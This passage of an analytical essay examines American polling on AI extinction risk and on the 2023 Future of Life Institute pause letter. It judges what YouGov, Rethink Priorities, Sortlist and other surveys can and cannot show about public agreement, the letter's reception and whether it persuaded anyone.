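Concern fell by 10 points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, too much to be due to chance. It rose again in the spring of 2025, reversing most of the fall. The 6-point rise from March to June 2025 is probably real but less certain than the earlier fall, because it is only slightly larger than the margin of error for the difference, which is about 5 points after allowing for weighting.

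Changes in concern about extinction only partly tracked the public's general mood about AI. Between December 2024 and March 2025, the share who expected AI to harm society rose from 34% to 40%, while concern about extinction stayed flat. Both rose between March and June.

Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. This figure doesn't continue the earlier series, because the question didn't name AI. The broader wording should in principle attract more concern, since it includes AI, but the second poll suggests that people may worry less when the pollster doesn't name the threat.

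Fewer Americans agree with the much stronger claim that everyone on Earth would die if anybody built an artificial superintelligence. In a YouGov poll that ended on 1 June 2026, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed (YouGov, 2026).

### How much the issue matters to voters

None of these questions measures salience, which is how much people think about an issue unprompted and how much it affects their choices. According to AI Impacts, fewer than 1% of Americans in 2023 considered AI the most important political issue. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Salience has probably risen, but these figures don't show by how much, because an issue is more likely to make someone's top two than to come first.

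In the same survey, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but 25% of the whole sample thought so and didn't rank AI among their top issues. That leaves about 2% who did rank it, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, barely more than the 6% of all voters who ranked AI among their top issues. Expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether people treated AI as a political priority.

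Jain thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) suggests that people avoid reminders of their own mortality and so react badly to talk of extinction. It finds little strong evidence that prominent warnings have increased public interest in regulating AI. The two explanations are compatible, but Jain's fits the survey better, because a quarter of voters were willing to say that extinction was likely and still prioritized something else.

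## How did AI Impacts and others use the polls to judge the letter?

People used the 2023 polls to back three different claims: that the public agreed with the letter's proposal, that it received the letter well, and that the letter changed people's minds. These claims need different evidence:

- For agreement, a pollster has to describe FLI's proposal accurately to a representative sample. Respondents don't need to have heard of the letter.
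- For a good reception, the pollster has to find people who already know the letter and ask what they think of it.
- For a change of mind, someone has to ask the same question before and after people come across the letter, and rule out other causes. Showing the letter to a random half of a sample would be one way to do it.

YouGov's April polls are evidence about whether people agreed with a pause, although the pause YouGov described was vaguer than the one in FLI's letter. They can't show how people received the letter or whom it persuaded, because YouGov didn't ask who had heard of the letter and hadn't asked about a pause before the letter came out.

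### AI Impacts described opinion without grading the letter

AI Impacts includes the 69% figure from the first poll in its list of surveys but warns that respondents had just read "a pro-pause message". Its September 2023 summary omits that figure and cites the second poll, where 58% supported a pause when asked without such a message. AI Impacts concluded that most people support a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI. It also warned that several organizations behind the surveys, including Rethink Priorities, might have agendas.

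The second half of the list is older, and AI Impacts labels most of it out of date, but its advice on reading surveys still applies. Answers to similar questions can differ because of the population, the method, the context and especially the phrasing. Some respondents also agree that AI will have huge consequences when a pollster raises the idea, but their answers to other questions don't reflect that belief. AI Impacts preferred comparisons in which one pollster repeats its own question. By that standard, a difference between one company's March poll and another's April poll should not be attributed to the letter.

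The September summary doesn't mention the letter. Zach Stein-Perlman, who compiled the list, knew of the letter, because he had posted its text to an online forum on 29 March. But five weeks before the letter's date, *The public supports regulating AI for safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) had concluded that Americans were worried about AI and would support regulation. It described the main challenge as helping the relevant people understand the problem and act well, "not making people care enough about AI to act at all". If that was right, widespread concern in April was not evidence that the letter had worked, because the concern already existed in February.

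### Support for a pause and support for the letter

Rethink Priorities was less careful to distinguish support for a pause from support for the letter. Supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents in its April poll, and it took this to mean "considerably more support than opposition for the AI open letter". But someone can want a pause and still dislike the letter, perhaps because it talks of nonhuman minds or because Musk signed it.

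People could also sign the letter without agreeing with it. In the spring of 2023, two MIT students interviewed early signatories for *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023). One of them, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, said he had "disagreed with almost every line". Another, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. A poll about pauses is therefore a poor guide to what the public thought of the letter.

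One study did ask Americans about FLI's actual request, and it found much less support. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group that favors caution, asked 300 people whether AI labs should stop training systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months. On average, 24% said yes, 37% maybe and 39% no. Among those who took a side, 38% were in favor, compared with 72% for YouGov's bare question. Asked whether the government should impose a moratorium if the labs failed to act, 22% said yes and 44% said no.

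The group recruited a small sample through Prolific and did not weight the answers. A commenter pointed out that Prolific's users are more liberal and more educated than the country as a whole. The pool alone probably doesn't explain the result, though, since Rethink Priorities drew on the same pool in the same month and estimated 51% support after weighting. The "maybe" option must have attracted some people who would otherwise have said yes. A pause on training systems "more advanced than GPT-4" also seems likely to have appealed to fewer people than a pause on "some kinds" of AI, which respondents could more easily take to mean whatever AI they disliked. The poll is weak evidence that most Americans opposed FLI's proposal, but it does weaken the case, based on YouGov's figures, that most agreed with it.

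The closest evidence on the letter's reception is a survey by the company Sortlist, which asked people about the letter itself. Wodecki (2023) reports in *Two-thirds of the Public Want to Pause Development of AI* that all 550 respondents, who lived in six countries in Europe and North America, had read the letter. Of these, 66% supported a pause, and 25% trusted the letter more because Musk had signed it. Wodecki doesn't report how many trusted it less for that reason, so Musk's overall effect on trust is unknown.

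Sortlist also asked how the letter had affected people's view of AI. For 44% the effect was neutral, and 25% said they now saw AI more positively, which is surprising because the letter was a warning. Wodecki concluded that the letter hadn't changed most people's views, but 44% is less than half. If the remaining 31% had come to see AI more negatively, then most respondents reported a change, though not all in the same direction.

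This is weak evidence. People are poor judges of what has persuaded them, and if the respondents were split evenly, there were only about 90 in each country. Wodecki's article doesn't explain how Sortlist found them or whether they had read the letter before the survey began. Anyone who had read it within ten days after it appeared was probably more interested in AI than most people.

### From the forum to FLI

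On 5 April, a member of the effective altruists' forum posted highlights of the first poll, with a caveat about its wording. One commenter came close to calling the letter a success, though the original poster did not. The commenter thought there had now been a "fire alarm" for advanced AI, meaning an event that makes it socially acceptable to worry about the technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had argued years earlier that there would be no such event.

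Another member replied that the concern might last only about a year. This was a fair guess, since concern about extinction fell for a while before partly recovering.

FLI used the polls in several ways, some more defensible than others. In May 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of Americans thought AI could put humankind's future at risk. Landon Klein, FLI's director of US policy, responded that public perception was "consistent with the need to take action" (quoted in NTD's *Majority of Americans Believe AI Threatens Humanity's Future, Poll Finds*). Klein's argument doesn't depend on what caused the worry or whether anyone had read the letter.

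Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had supported the letter, made a bolder claim in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023). He said that they had wanted to see how people responded, and that the results were "mindblowing". He said the public was "very, very concerned" and that several later surveys had confirmed this. The surveys did find concern, but Tallinn presented it as a response to the letter, and none of them had shown that it was.

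By the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre had stopped citing the polls and described the letter as having "represented" a widespread and growing concern. This is a more modest account, in which the letter expressed a worry that already existed.

Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (September 2023) gave the letter more credit. It said the organizers had failed to get a pause but might be winning a longer battle. According to Axios, the debate had "deepened public unease", the letter had helped normalize expressing deep fears about AI, and voters "began to repeatedly express concern to pollsters". Axios cited no particular poll for this.

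Voters had been telling pollsters this for years. AI Impacts lists a 2017 survey by the polling company Morning Consult in which 50% agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. But pollsters started asking about AI much more often in 2023. AI Impacts lists six surveys from January to March and thirteen from April to June. The letter played some part in the increase, since YouGov quoted it in a question within two weeks, but ChatGPT's success would have made AI a popular subject for polls anyway.

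Axios also quoted a critic, Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection. Hoffman thought the letter had damaged its authors' credibility with AI developers, whose cooperation they needed. A poll of the general public couldn't measure that sort of damage.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its own survey, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, on 19 October 2025. The research firm Bryson Gillette had questioned 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October. Three days after publishing the results, FLI released a public statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The survey report doesn't mention the statement, but its timing and the overlap between its questions and the statement suggest a connection.

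In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read a definition of "superhuman AI" and a line on the "enormous benefits" that proponents expected and the "extreme risks" that critics feared. Then 64% said that nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should. This is much better evidence of support for a specific proposal than anything from April 2023, because respondents knew which kind of AI the question was about.

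FLI's figure for an immediate pause is weaker because respondents could support more than one approach. An immediate pause had 64% support and slow, heavily regulated development had 73%, so at least 37% of respondents must have supported both, although companies can't do both at once. Those respondents were probably just expressing a wish for caution.

### What Americans thought before the letter

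FLI dated its letter 22 March 2023, but the public didn't hear of it until about 29 March. Americans already leaned towards caution by then. Monmouth University (2023) found in late January that 55% worried about AI as a threat to the human race, up from 44% in 2015, and that 55% favored a federal agency to regulate AI. Clermont (2023) reported in *Artificial Intelligence Survey Results*, a memo dated 9 March, that voters wanted the federal government to regulate AI.

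Two other polls were closer in time to the letter, but their dates are less certain. Dupont, Wride and colleagues (2023) report in *What does the public think about AI?* that 50% of adults in a Public First poll liked the idea of a new regulator. They date the fieldwork only to "March 2023", and Public First posted its tables on 30 March, a day after press coverage of the letter began. AI Impacts dates the poll to 19 March. If that is right, nobody who took part could have read about the letter.

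The progressive think tank Data for Progress also polled voters in March. Kacholia reports in *Voters Are Concerned About ChatGPT and Support More Regulation of AI* that 56% wanted the country to slow AI progress, even if this somewhat reduced growth and competitiveness. AI Impacts dates the poll to 24 March, two days after the date on FLI's letter but five days before the press reported on it, so respondents were very unlikely to have been reacting to the letter.

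A difference between one of these polls and a later one may not show the letter's effect. Monmouth found 55% in favor of a regulator in January, and Rethink Priorities found 70% in April with a very similar question. But the share who expected AI to do more good than harm also differed, from 9% in Monmouth's poll to 48% in Rethink Priorities'. A letter warning of profound risks can't have made people that much more optimistic about AI. Most of that gap must come from the polls' methods, including Monmouth's description of AI as computers that think for themselves and the extra answer options that Rethink Priorities offered. The rise in support for a regulator could also come from these differences in method.

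Publication dates can mislead too. *Preliminary survey results* (Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, 2023) reported that agreement in the United States and Europe that AI needs careful management had risen from 83% in 2018 to 91%. It was published on 17 April, when the letter was still in the news, but AI Impacts dates the survey to 8 February, before the letter came out.

A better test is to look for pollsters who asked the same questions before and after the letter, as at least four did. The Pew figures come from *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise*, by America's New Majority Project, and the rest come from AI Impacts' list.

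| Question | Before the letter | After the letter |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 38%, December 2022 | 52%, summer 2023 |
| AI-generated text is bad for society (YouGov) | 36%, January 2023 | 34%, May 2023 |
| AI-generated text is good for society (YouGov) | 13%, January 2023 | 19%, May 2023 |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI (Data for Progress) | 62%, March 2023 | 62%, September 2023 |
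| Government should act to prevent job losses from AI (Ipsos) | 64%, March 2023 | 63%, April 2023 |

Concern rose a lot on Pew's question, but there was no general shift in opinion. Support for a federal agency didn't change, support for government action on jobs barely did, and people became slightly more favorable toward AI-generated text. The letter might have contributed to the rise in Pew's figure, but so might ChatGPT, which came out only weeks before Pew's December measurement, or GPT-4, which OpenAI released eight days before the date on the letter. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which followed in May, might have contributed too. AI Impacts lists a Pew reading of 37% from 2021, so the rise was sudden rather than part of a steady trend. But without a reading from just before the letter, we can't tell how much of the 14-point rise, if any, came from each of these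 events.

Low awareness of AI also limits how much the letter could have done by itself. Two polls taken in the months before it appeared found that many people hadn't heard of ChatGPT. In the Data for Progress poll, 55% of voters had heard nothing at all about it, and only 10% had heard a lot. Monmouth had found more awareness in January, when 60% said they had heard of products such as ChatGPT. The letter is unlikely to have been better known than ChatGPT by 3 April.

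### Could the letter have changed minds?

The Existential Risk Observatory's study comes closest to a direct test. The Observatory asked 300 respondents about a pause, showed each group one or more media items on the dangers of AI, and then asked again. The items included a CNN interview with Stuart Russell and a CNBC interview with the psychologist Gary Marcus, both of whom had signed the letter, and Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for a complete shutdown.

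The share who said yes to FLI's pause rose from 24% to 39%, and the share who said no fell from 39% to 27%. Support for a government moratorium rose from 22% to 35%. Support for a pause was highest, at 54%, after the interviews with Russell and Marcus, who argued directly for one. Support fell in the group that saw an item from Fox News.

These changes are too large to be chance, but they may overstate how much people were persuaded. The study had no control group that saw something irrelevant. Respondents answered the same questions before and after an item about AI risk, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Each group had only 50 people, so the margin of error for a single percentage is about 14 points and comparisons between the news outlets are unreliable. The study also measured opinion immediately after respondents saw the item, when any effect would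 be strongest.

Even taken at face value, a 15-point effect would have been hard to detect in national polls. If one in ten American adults had watched such an interview and the effect had not faded, national support would have risen by 1.5 points. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error twice that size. The letter and its coverage could therefore have persuaded millions of people without causing a detectable change in the 2023 polls.

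### What the signatories wanted from it

Judging the letter by the polls assumes that it was meant to win support for a pause, but Struckman and Kupiec's interviews suggest that many signatories had other aims. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and more than a few thought it unrealistic or the wrong step. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed had expected one.

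They did agree that AI companies were moving too fast, and they wanted the letter to get attention. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, who works on robot ethics, was thinking of regulators, because "a thousand signatures won't make a difference". Others hoped to reach the public, and some of them wanted people to understand the technology better and stop seeing it as either a miracle or a mortal threat.

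Signatories who wanted that might not have been pleased to learn that 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. They would have wanted people's answers to be better informed, which YouGov didn't measure. Signatories who mainly wanted attention would have needed to know how many people had heard of the letter or were thinking about AI more than before. Fewer than 1% of Americans considered AI the most important political issue that year, so even if the letter got the public's attention, it didn't make AI a leading political concern.

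The interviews also have weaknesses. Only about a quarter of those approached took part, and nearly all of them had been among the first to sign, so the tens of thousands who signed later may have been more hopeful. The interviews also took place after it was clear that the labs weren't going to pause, so participants may have misremembered what they had expected. But Tegmark, too, said afterwards that he hadn't expected an immediate pause, and signatories who disagreed with the letter's request almost certainly signed for other reasons.
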